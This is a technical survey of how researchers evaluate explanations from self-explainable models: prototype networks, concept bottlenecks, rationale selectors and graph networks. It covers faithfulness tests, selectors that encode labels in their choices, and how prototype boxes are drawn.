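# Measuring the quality of explanations from self-explainable models

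## Self-explainable models and why their explanations are hard to grade

A self-explainable model is a machine-learning model that computes its prediction from units its designers intend as its explanation, such as typical examples, named concepts or selected pieces of the input. For example, a bird classifier could score how closely a photograph resembles each of a few stored pictures of sparrows, then add up the scores to make its prediction. Users would read those same scores as the reason for the prediction. The idea has several names, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms.

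The more common approach is post-hoc explanation. A developer trains an ordinary neural network, called a black box because its internal numbers mean nothing to a reader, and then runs a separate method to estimate why the network gave a particular output. The result is often a relevance map, which assigns each pixel or feature a share in the output. But the separate method adds its own assumptions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, warned that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one classification, none of them the actual reason. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, likewise write that an explanation can look plausible to people and still miss the model's internal reasoning. Plausibility is how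 well an explanation convinces people, and faithfulness is how well it describes what the model computed.

Self-explainable models are attractive because their design could ensure that their explanations match the model's logic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that the explanation represents that logic exactly. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already asked whether self-explainable graph neural networks meet that standard.

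### The main families

Whole-image prototype models compare an input with complete typical examples. In Li and colleagues' network, an encoder turns a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit into an embedding, a vector of 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes as vectors in the same space. It measures the squared distance from the input to each prototype and converts weighted sums of those distances into class probabilities. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture that people can inspect. Two extra terms in the training objective pull every prototype towards some training example and every training example towards some prototype. The model reached 99.22% accuracy on test digits, against 99.23% for a regular convolutional network trained for comparison.

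Part-prototype models work on pieces of an image. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Its backbone, a pretrained image network that supplies the encoder, produces a 7-by-7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the photograph. For each prototype the model finds the closest patch, at distance d, and computes a similarity score

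log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, the model starts with 2,000 of them. One stage of training moves every prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so that each has a real picture to represent it. In a worked example from the paper, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing. The last layer weights such scores and sums them into a total for each species.

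In a concept bottleneck model, each intermediate unit stands for a named concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as f(g(x)), where g scores the concepts in the input x and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. Their bird model has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and their knee x-ray model has 10 clinical variables, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The image can influence the answer only through the concepts, so a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that score and read off the new severity grade. However, someone must label the concepts in the training data.

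Other models select part of the input and predict from the selection. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one module to pick words from a beer review and another to predict the ratings from those words alone, with a penalty on long or scattered selections. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the selection should be a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The same design exists for graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges between them. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes an extractor q that picks a subgraph of the input graph G and a classifier f that labels it, so the whole model is g(G) = f(q(G)).

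A language model that writes a sentence about its own answer does not belong on this list, because the sentence is another output and nothing in the set-up forces the model to compute the answer from it. *Rationalization* (2017) reports an early, clear case, in which a translation network generates natural-language explanations and the test is whether they suit the situation. An explanation can pass that test regardless of what drove the decision. Someone could build a system whose answering stage receives only the written text, which would make the text a stage of the computation, but readers can't tell from fluent prose alone which kind of system produced it.

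### A toy model

Suppose the embedding space is a plane with two classes, A and B, and each class has two prototypes. The model assigns each input the class of its nearest prototype. The calculation for the input (0.2, 0.3) is as follows.

| Prototype | Position | Squared distance from (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0, 0) | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |
| B1 | (1, 0) | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 |
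| B2 | (1, 1) | 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 |

The prediction is class A, and the explanation is "A1 is the nearest prototype, at squared distance 0.13".

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) proposes KMEx, a method that turns a trained network into a self-explainable model. KMEx keeps the network's encoder, discards its classifier and clusters the training embeddings of each class. The cluster centres serve as prototypes, and each new input is assigned to the class of the nearest one. Although KMEx starts from a black box, the paper does not count it as a post-hoc method, because the result is a new model whose predictions come from the prototypes.

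The statement about A1 is a local explanation, which gives a reason for one decision. The four prototypes and the nearest-prototype rule together form a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. In image models, the global explanation is usually a gallery of prototypes, and the local one is a relevance map that marks where the input resembles a given prototype. ProtoVAE, a whole-image model (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022), produces its maps by propagating the similarity score backwards through the encoder under fixed rules. This procedure is separate from the prediction, so some of what a user sees from a self-explainable model comes from post-hoc methods.

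With these four points, the class depends only on the first coordinate, and anything below 0.5 is A. The second coordinate determines whether the explanation names A1 or A2, but does not affect the class. The explanation "A1 is the nearest prototype" therefore describes the computation accurately, but includes a detail that is not needed to determine the class.

### Why grading is hard

In the toy model, anyone can check the explanation against the rule. For a trained network there is usually no correct explanation to check against, because people built an explanation into it when they could not read the rule from its weights. The beer reviews are a rare partial exception. About a thousand of them have human labels marking which aspect each sentence discusses. Lei and colleagues found that 96.3% of the words their model selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared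 with 80.6% for a baseline that used attention weights and 38.3% for a simpler linear classifier. These are good results, but they measure agreement with people about which text is relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A model that relied on an irrelevant word and displayed that word would score lower, even though its explanation was accurate.

Models also give explanations in different units. ProtoPNet shows image patches with similarity scores, a concept bottleneck shows attribute scores, and the review model shows a phrase. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. There is no standard way to convert one unit into another, and counting units does not help much, because a reader may need a few seconds for five named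 concepts and much longer for five unlabelled bird patches.

An explanation can also be correct but nearly uninformative. In an example from Azzolin and colleagues, one classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge, and another accepts only graphs in which no node is isolated. The smallest subgraph that either one accepts is a single edge. The two models can therefore give identical explanations for every graph they both accept, even though they disagree on other graphs. A user could not tell from those explanations which rule a model follows.

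Given these difficulties, many papers have reported accuracy and shown example visualisations. Chen and colleagues chose not to quantify the interpretability of ProtoPNet's units because the available dataset of labelled visual concepts might lack the concepts a bird classifier detects. Instead, they reported that accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than the matching black box's, and they walked through the model's reasoning on chosen images. Gautam and colleagues tabulated how three prototype models had been evaluated in their original papers. All three evaluations used visualisation to assess transparency and accuracy to assess faithfulness, and only ProtoVAE's also tested whether the explanations were robust.

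Accuracy is a poor measure of explanation quality. Deleting A2 and B2 from the toy model doesn't change the class of any input, so accuracy stays the same, but inputs near the top of the plane lose the prototypes that represented them. Pictures show the explanation itself, but a paper has room for only a few of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, and its authors choose which ones to include.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. Eight years later, in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) still found no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability. They propose dividing a model's computation into pieces, stating what each piece does and giving evidence for it, then doing the same for how the pieces combine. They did this for a cardiovascular risk model in clinical use in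 New Zealand. The test can establish that a complete explanation exists, but it can't determine which of two image classifiers gives better explanations of itself.

### Three requirements

The ProtoVAE paper contains one of the more explicit attempts to say what a self-explainable model should achieve. It sets three requirements, in which "concepts" covers prototypes as well:

- A model is transparent if (i) it performs its task by means of its concepts, without recourse to a complex black box, and (ii) people can view those concepts in input space, for example as images.
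- A model is diverse if its concepts represent non-overlapping information in the embedding space.
- A model is trustworthy if (i) its performance matches that of the closest black-box counterpart, (ii) its explanations are robust, in that similar images yield similar explanations, and (iii) its explanations represent the real contribution of the input features to the prediction.

These targets are useful, but they don't fully specify what makes an explanation good. A model could match a black box's accuracy and still give worthless explanations, because accuracy measures only predictions. "Non-overlapping information" is ambiguous even for the toy model, because A1 and A2 occupy different places but differ only in the coordinate that is irrelevant to the class.

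The definitions also lacked thresholds, and the effect is visible in the paper's table of which models satisfy which requirements. The table marks SENN, an earlier network that behaves locally like a linear model over learned concepts, as trustworthy. Yet in the paper's experiments, SENN reaches 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 83.9% for the black box. That 7.6-point deficit is hard to reconcile with the accuracy condition. ProtoVAE, at 84.6%, is the only model marked as satisfying all three requirements. Largely the same group later turned the requirements into numerical scores.

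### Objectivity and levels of evaluation

Gautam and colleagues describe that later scoring framework as "quantitative and objective", but note that a model's interpretability still depends on visual analysis of its prototypes. "Objective" here can mean that anyone who runs the calculation gets the same number, or that the number measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

The average distance between prototypes could serve as a home-made score for diversity. In the toy model, it is 1.14. Multiplying every coordinate by ten, including those of the inputs, raises the score to 11.4, although each input keeps its class and its nearest prototype. The score is reproducible, but the increase reflects only the scale of the plane. A panel of ornithologists asked whether the prototypes capture the variety within a species might come closer to measuring diversity, although a second panel could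 well disagree with the first.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the model's help, such as doctors making diagnoses, and evaluators measure whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors or discover new facts. An important baseline is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. This kind of evaluation provides the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that language processing researchers rarely attempt it.

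Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, correct or not, from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. For the toy model and the input (0.2, 0.3), a good answer to this last task is "move the first coordinate past 0.5". A participant who instead proposed moving the input away from A1 towards A2 would have understood the explanation but misunderstood the model.

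Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of explanation quality to compute a proxy, such as sparsity, without human participants. Most scores for self-explainable models are of this type because they are easy to run and objective in the sense that they can be reproduced. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. That advice suits proxies for how easily people understand an explanation, but it suits faithfulness less well, because a participant can find an explanation clear without knowing what the network computed. A faithfulness score needs a different check, such as testing it on a model whose reasoning the experimenter already knows.

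## Faithfulness: does the explanation describe the computation?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility, because confusing the two can do harm. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

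They conclude from this that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because anyone able to compare an explanation with the computation would already understand the model. Human labels of the correct evidence can't measure it either, as the beer reviews showed. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

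### The argument from design

The claim that design guarantees faithfulness rests on this argument:

1. The model computes its prediction only from the units it displays.
2. Each displayed unit is what it appears to be, so a score labelled "bone spur" measures bone spurs.
3. Therefore, the explanation is faithful.

The conclusion is reasonable if both premises hold. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and they want these models to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information from different words. Several groups treated these weights as inherently interpretable before later experiments cast doubt on this. Pictures of prototypes and names of concepts can also mislead, as later sections discuss, but the claim that the prediction depends only on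 the displayed units already has a problem.

That claim usually holds only for the last stage of the model. A classifier that receives eight words of a review can't use the other words, but the selector that picked those eight read the whole review. The design doesn't guarantee anything about why the selector picked them. Prototype models have the same structure, since a large backbone network processes the image before the model compares it with any prototype.

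The display can also leave out units that matter. In the toy model from the previous section, the explanation "A1 is the nearest prototype, at squared distance 0.13" depends on three other distances that it omits. An interface could easily show all four distances, but ProtoPNet's 2,000 similarity scores are too many to display usefully, so a user who sees the top few sees only some of the terms in the sum.

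### Keeping and removing the explanation

The standard tests alter the input and run the model again. Let f(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class on the full input x. Let e be the part of the input that the explanation names, and let x∖e be everything else. Then

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(e)

necessity gap = f(x) − f(x∖e).

A small sufficiency gap means the named part supports the prediction alone, and a large necessity gap means the prediction weakens without that part. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, uses these formulas under the names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness". It applies them to post-hoc explainers, but they require only a model and a selected part of the input.

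Small sufficiency gaps and large necessity gaps can mislead unless they are compared with the gaps for random parts of the same size. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.85 on the explanation alone and 0.40 with the explanation removed. The sufficiency gap is 0.05 and the necessity gap is 0.50. If removing a random part of the same size lowers the probability to 0.45, that part has a necessity gap of 0.45, and the explanation beats it by only 0.05. Most of the original drop came from damaging the input at all. Likewise, the 0.85 would mean little if a random part kept alone gave 0.84. An evaluator should average over many random parts, since a single one could happen to include or miss the important evidence.

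A method can improve its sufficiency score by selecting more of the input, because the whole input is always a sufficient explanation. Rathee and colleagues therefore average the gaps over explanations that keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the elements, and report sparsity separately.

A necessity score can also underrate an accurate explanation. If a beer review praises the colour in two sentences and either one is enough for a positive prediction, deleting one doesn't change the prediction. An explanation that names only the deleted sentence would get a necessity gap of zero, even if the model did use that sentence.

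Both tests feed the model inputs unlike its training data, and nobody knows in advance how it will respond. The toy model, whose class depends only on the first coordinate, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. If we "remove" the first coordinate of the input (0.2, 0.3) by setting it to zero, we get (0, 0.3), which is still in class A, so the only feature that matters appears unnecessary. For the input (0.8, 0.3), the same operation changes the class from B to A, so the feature appears necessary. The test result depends on zero being where the A prototypes are.

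One remedy is to replace the removed features with values drawn from the data. Rathee and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of these draws for which the predicted class stays the same. If the toy inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, keeping the first coordinate of (0.2, 0.3) and redrawing the second gives a score of 100%, while keeping the second and redrawing the first gives 50%. These scores are correct and no longer depend on an arbitrary zero. Rathee and colleagues argue that the method keeps altered inputs within the original distribution, but that claim seems too strong when features are related. For example, pixels drawn from different photographs can each have a normal value but together form an image unlike any real photograph.

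### Selectors that encode the answer

A selector can read a beer review, work out whether it is positive, and pass on a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't. The classifier sees only the punctuation mark and gives the right answer. The prediction depends entirely on the selection, as designed, but a user who sees only a comma learns nothing about the beer.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early description of this failure, including the punctuation example, and called it degeneration. In another of its examples, the selector keeps the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. Training can lead to such codes because it rewards the selector and classifier together for accuracy and short selections, and a code achieves both.

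The usual tests handle this case badly. If an evaluator gives the classifier only the comma, the sufficiency gap is exactly zero, because the classifier never received anything else. The result of the necessity test depends on whether the review contains another comma. If it does, the selector can use that one when the evaluator deletes the first, and the prediction stays the same, which correctly shows that the explanation was unnecessary. If it doesn't, the selector can no longer send the answer, so the prediction may change and make the comma look essential.

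Yu and colleagues instead train a separate classifier on the words left out. If the selection contains the real evidence, this classifier should predict poorly. They tried this on sentences about the appearance of beers, with selections of about eight words. One version of their selector first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that label to pick words, which makes a code especially easy to learn.

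| Selection method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Label-aware selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware selector, trained against a leftover classifier | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware selector nearly matched the 87.1% accuracy of a classifier given the full text. But the words it left out were more informative than those left out by a random selection, a serious failure for a method that is supposed to extract the evidence. To fix this, the method in the last row penalises the selector during training when a third network can predict the label from the unselected words. This lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and made the unselected words much less informative. The remaining 73.6% accuracy from those words does not necessarily indicate a code, since a review can contain more clues than fit into eight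 words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case in L2X, a method that trains a selector and a classifier jointly. When L2X could select only one of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image of a handwritten digit, it reached 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel can't show which of ten digits an image contains, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, using a different location for each digit. Better optimisation would make such explanations worse, because Jethani and colleagues also proved that the best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and training penalises larger selections.

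To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues train an independent classifier, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. The masks don't depend on the image, so the classifier has no code to learn. They then give EVAL-X the pixels each method selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
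| REAL-X, the paper's own method | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X drops to roughly the level of guessing. A common alternative is to retrain a classifier on the selector's masked images, which avoids showing a model unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues point out that this would not reveal the problem, because the new classifier could learn the same code.

The exact figures call for some caution, for two reasons. REAL-X trains its own classifier on random masks, just as EVAL-X does, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Also, hiding each of the 784 pixels with probability one half almost always leaves between 350 and 434 visible, so an image with one visible pixel is far from anything EVAL-X saw in training. Neither point changes the conclusion about L2X, because no classifier could reach 96% accuracy from one pixel unless the choice of pixel encoded the class.

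Jointly trained selectors can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, would make cardiac imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level might make a chest x-ray more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose a scan and pass on only that scan, so that the choice itself indicates whether troponin was abnormal. The user then sees relevant evidence but not that troponin affected the prediction. In a synthetic dataset with such a switching variable, L2X selected the variable in 24.3% of cases and INVASE in 41.1%, while REAL-X always selected it.

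In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for traces of such codes in several ordinary language models. They trained a new network to guess each model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For the design by Lei and colleagues, the guesses were right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, which trains its selector and classifier separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. Length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted decisions better when taken from the selected text than from the full text.

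These results show that the selections carry information users wouldn't notice, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that the results don't prove the classifiers use it. If negative reviewers tend to put their complaints near the end, even an honest selection would reveal the label through its position.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a case without any strange code. A fictional review calls a film an interesting history of Iran but regrets that it is short. A selector could base its verdict on "Iran" and then pass "disappointed" to the classifier only because that word produces the same verdict. The highlight looks sensible but hides the real basis of the decision.

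Under the definition that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature, all these highlights count as faithful, because the highlighted text was provably the classifier's only input. They conclude that faithfulness isn't enough and that an explanation must also work as people expect. Another reading is that the definition covers too little of the model. A highlighted comma accurately describes the classifier's input but leaves out the stage that read the review, so it isn't a faithful account of the whole computation. On either reading, the architecture alone doesn't ensure that an explanation is good.

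In their proposed alternative, the model instead predicts from the full text first, then selects words as evidence for that prediction, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same result. This removes the incentive to encode the prediction in the choice of words, because the model predicts before it selects. But the design also loses its original appeal, since the selected words are now evidence for a decision that a black box has already made.

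### Graph networks

Christiansen and colleagues tested the design argument on self-explainable graph networks. One model, GISST, learns an importance score for each edge and feature and shows the most important subgraph. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with learned prototypes and show which parts of the graph activate those prototypes. They used two sets of chemical compounds and two sets of synthetic graphs to test the models. In one synthetic set, Ba2Motif, the label depends only on whether the graph contains a house shape or a ring of five nodes.

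They used three measures. The first, called unfaithfulness, compares the model's class probabilities on the full graph G with those on the explanation E:

Unf = 1 − exp(−KL(p(Y|G) ‖ p(Y|E))).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.90 on the full graph and 0.85 on the explanation, KL and Unf are both about 0.011. The other two measures use only the final labels. Each is the share of graphs for which the prediction changes between right and wrong, either when only the explanation is kept (lower is better) or when the explanation is removed (higher is better).

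For each explanation, Christiansen and colleagues also scored a random subgraph of the same size. The table gives some of their averages over five runs. The compounds in BBBP are labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and those in MUTAG by whether they cause mutations. BaMS is the other synthetic set.

| Data and model | Accuracy | Changed when only this part is kept: explanation / random | Changed when this part is removed: explanation / random |
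|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP, PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP, GISST | 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG, ProtGNN | 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Ba2Motif, PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ba2Motif, PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| BaMS, PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

PIGNN+P does well on BBBP but fails on Ba2Motif, despite perfect accuracy on that dataset. Removing its explanation changed the outcome for only 1% of the graphs, which suggests that the network relied on something outside the subgraph it displayed. ProtGNN has a seemingly good unfaithfulness of 0.00 on MUTAG, but the random-subgraph baseline gets the same score.

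Christiansen and colleagues excluded ProtGNN's scores on the synthetic datasets because its accuracy there was poor, leaving 14 combinations of model and dataset. On average scores, random subgraphs matched or beat the explanations in five of the 14 combinations for unfaithfulness, three in the tests that kept only the selected part, and seven in the tests that removed it. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the exact counts are only a rough guide. The paper describes the models as better at necessary explanations than sufficient ones, but by its own definitions the scores indicate the opposite.

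The BaMS row probably reflects the test more than the explanations. All four values are 0.54, with no variation between runs to two decimal places. This would happen if the network gave every cut-up graph the same label, whichever part was missing. If so, the cut-up graphs were so unfamiliar to the network that the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose faithfulness when they translate a prototype into nodes and edges, because the translation is inexact. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence against this in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*. They masked the prototypes that a model weights most heavily for a class, and report that neither ProtGNN nor PGIB, a similar model, explained its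 classes faithfully by this test. The test acts on the prototypes themselves, so inexact translation can't fully account for the result. However, other prototypes could carry the same information and compensate for the masked ones. Liu and colleagues also designed the test alongside a competing model of their own, so an independent replication would help.

Passing these tests isn't enough either. The single-edge explanations that Azzolin and colleagues described are perfectly sufficient, but they fit two different rules.

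### Agreement with a black box

"Faithful" has another meaning in work on prototype models. Gautam and colleagues call a self-explainable model faithful if its accuracy and its explanations match those of the closest black box, usually an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. To compare explanations, they use relevance maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until each pixel has a share of it.

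At each pixel, they take the largest absolute relevance across the colour channels, then divide by the total so that the map sums to one. If m(w,h) is the resulting value for the self-explainable model at pixel (w,h), and b(w,h) is the value for the black box, the score is

D = Σ m(w,h) log(m(w,h) / b(w,h)),

summed over all pixels. This is again a KL divergence, so zero means identical maps. For an image with two pixels, suppose that the black box assigns them 0.5 each and the self-explainable model assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a pixel that counts in favour of a class looks the same as one that counts equally against it.

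On MNIST, the average divergence over 100 test images was 0.130 for KMEx, 0.656 for ProtoVAE, 0.696 for FLINT (which adds an interpreter network with a learned dictionary of attributes), and 0.749 for a whole-image version of ProtoPNet. KMEx also had the lowest divergence on the six other datasets. Gautam and colleagues say this is expected, because KMEx keeps the black box's encoder, where most of the computation happens. The other models' encoders were trained differently, so their maps could diverge far more.

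Whether a self-explainable model should score lower for reasoning differently from the original black box depends on what the explanation is for. If a company converts its existing black box to KMEx to learn how the old network behaves, divergence from that network is a defect. If the self-explainable model will make the decisions itself, its explanation needs to describe its own computation, and the black box is irrelevant. A better model could even score lower. For example, if an x-ray classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, a replacement that ignores the stamp and examines the joint would get a worse score than one that copied the mistake.

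The comparison would make more sense if models with the same predictions always reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption and identify it as the basis of several faithfulness tests, without endorsing it. The toy model is a counterexample. Removing A2 and B2 doesn't change the class it gives any input, but the explanation for the input (0.2, 0.9) changes because the nearest prototype is A2 in the full model and A1 in the reduced one. Each explanation is correct for its own model. The same thing may be happening in the MNIST results. ProtoPNet and the black box both average 99.4% accuracy, so a typical pair must agree on at least about 98.8% of the test images, but their relevance maps differ considerably. Either the two networks reach the same answers in different ways or the maps are unreliable, and in both cases the difference isn't evidence that ProtoPNet's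 explanations misdescribe its computation.

A more accurate name for this score would be "agreement with the black box". It also needs a reference point, as the graph measures did. Training the black box twice from different random starting weights and comparing the two sets of maps would show how much the maps normally differ between networks with the same design.

### A criterion in place of a score

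All the tests so far change inputs or compare maps. Merry and colleagues instead examine the computation itself, using the piece-by-piece test described earlier. They represent a model as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries a value to the next operation. An annotation is a claim about one part of this graph, together with the evidence for it.

A model is inherently explainable under this criterion if every node, and every step that combines nodes, has a valid annotation, ending with an annotation that covers the whole model. The evidence for an annotation can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing part of the model and observing the effect. It must be strong enough to satisfy the intended audience.

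The toy model passes easily. Four annotations describe the four distance calculations, and a further one describes how the model picks the class with the smallest distance. We can also prove with algebra the rule that class A lies below 0.5 on the first coordinate. For a point (x, y), the squared distance to A1 is x² + y² and the squared distance to B1 is (x − 1)² + y². The first is smaller exactly when x is below 0.5, and the same holds for A2 and B2.

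Merry and colleagues' main example is PREDICT, the cardiovascular risk model mentioned earlier. They wrote one annotation for each of its 12 predictors, four for groups of predictors such as demographics and biomarkers, and one for how the groups combine into a risk. For age, they wrote that each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, and gave the coefficient in the formula as evidence. They drafted the explanation with generative AI tools, then checked it by hand against the original publications.

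Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement to explain combinations of parts. In a linear regression with 10,000 features, every coefficient has a simple meaning, so explaining the parts is trivial. But "all 10,000 features add up" is not a useful explanation for most audiences, so the model fails unless someone finds meaningful groups. A dense neural network fails earlier. Even one with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹) possible sets of connections. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because nobody would search the sets blindly, but the network has no natural boundaries to help an investigator find the sets that do something describable.

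The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. It does show the limits of the argument from design. In KMEx, displaying the prototypes covers only the last few operations. The nearest-prototype rule would be easy to annotate and prove, but a full explanation would also need hypotheses and evidence for the deep convolutional encoder that precedes it.

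Merry and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is time-consuming and has no supporting tools yet. They also caution against reporting the percentage of a model explained, because it is hard to know in advance which parts matter most. In a prototype classifier, the unexplained part includes the step that turns an image into a position near one prototype or another.

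## Image prototypes: does the picture show what the model detects?

A part-prototype network explains its prediction by drawing a box on the photograph and showing a patch from a training image beside it, to suggest that the two look alike. The argument from design depends on the assumption that each displayed unit is what it appears to be. For a picture, this amounts to two claims. The location claim is that the pixels in the box produced the similarity score. The meaning claim is that the prototype stands for the same thing, such as a wing, in every photograph. A model can satisfy either claim without the other, and researchers have built separate metrics for each.

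### How the network draws the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, set out the procedure that ProtoPNet introduced:

1. The backbone produces the 7-by-7 grid of embeddings described earlier, called a feature map. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels.
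2. A prototype's similarity scores for the 49 cells form a similarity map.
3. The model passes only the largest score, called the prototype's activation, to the last layer.
4. For display, the software enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph, filling in values smoothly between the cells.
5. The software marks the pixels in the top 10% of the enlarged map and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all.

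The first three steps produce the prediction. Enlarging the map and drawing the box happen afterwards and affect only the picture, so the classifier's design guarantees nothing about them.

The highest-valued 10% of the photograph's pixels is about 5,018 pixels, roughly the area of five cells, although only one cell supplied the activation. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, point out that some highlighted areas may therefore contribute nothing to the prediction. The percentile rule also marks 10% of the pixels however poor the match is, so a box appears even when the prototype resembles nothing in the photograph. If the high values fall in two opposite corners, the box covers nearly the whole photograph.

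Tan and colleagues split the classification weights of an ordinary trained network into a few part-prototypes per class. They average each prototype's score over all the cells instead of taking the maximum, so the cells' contributions add up exactly to the class score. But these contributions still belong to cells in the feature map, and the method enlarges them for display in the usual way, so it doesn't establish which pixels were responsible.

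### Why a grid cell need not match the pixels beneath it

Enlarging the map assumes that the top-left cell describes the top-left of the photograph, but prediction doesn't require this. Suppose a bird's head produces a strong match in the fourth column of the grid, and we add a final operation that moves every embedding one column to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the first. Each prototype is still compared with the same 49 embeddings, only in a different order. The maximum, the class scores and the accuracy stay the same, but the box moves 32 pixels to the right and may now cover the bird's back.

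Real networks don't contain an operation like this, but they mix information between positions. In a layer of 3-by-3 filters, each position's output depends on that position and its immediate neighbours. After two layers it depends on a 5-by-5 area, and after ten on a 21-by-21 area. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, so each later step spans more of the photograph. The area that can influence a cell is called its receptive field, and in a deep network it can be far larger than the square beneath the cell. The cell at a bird's head could therefore respond to water beside the bird's feet.

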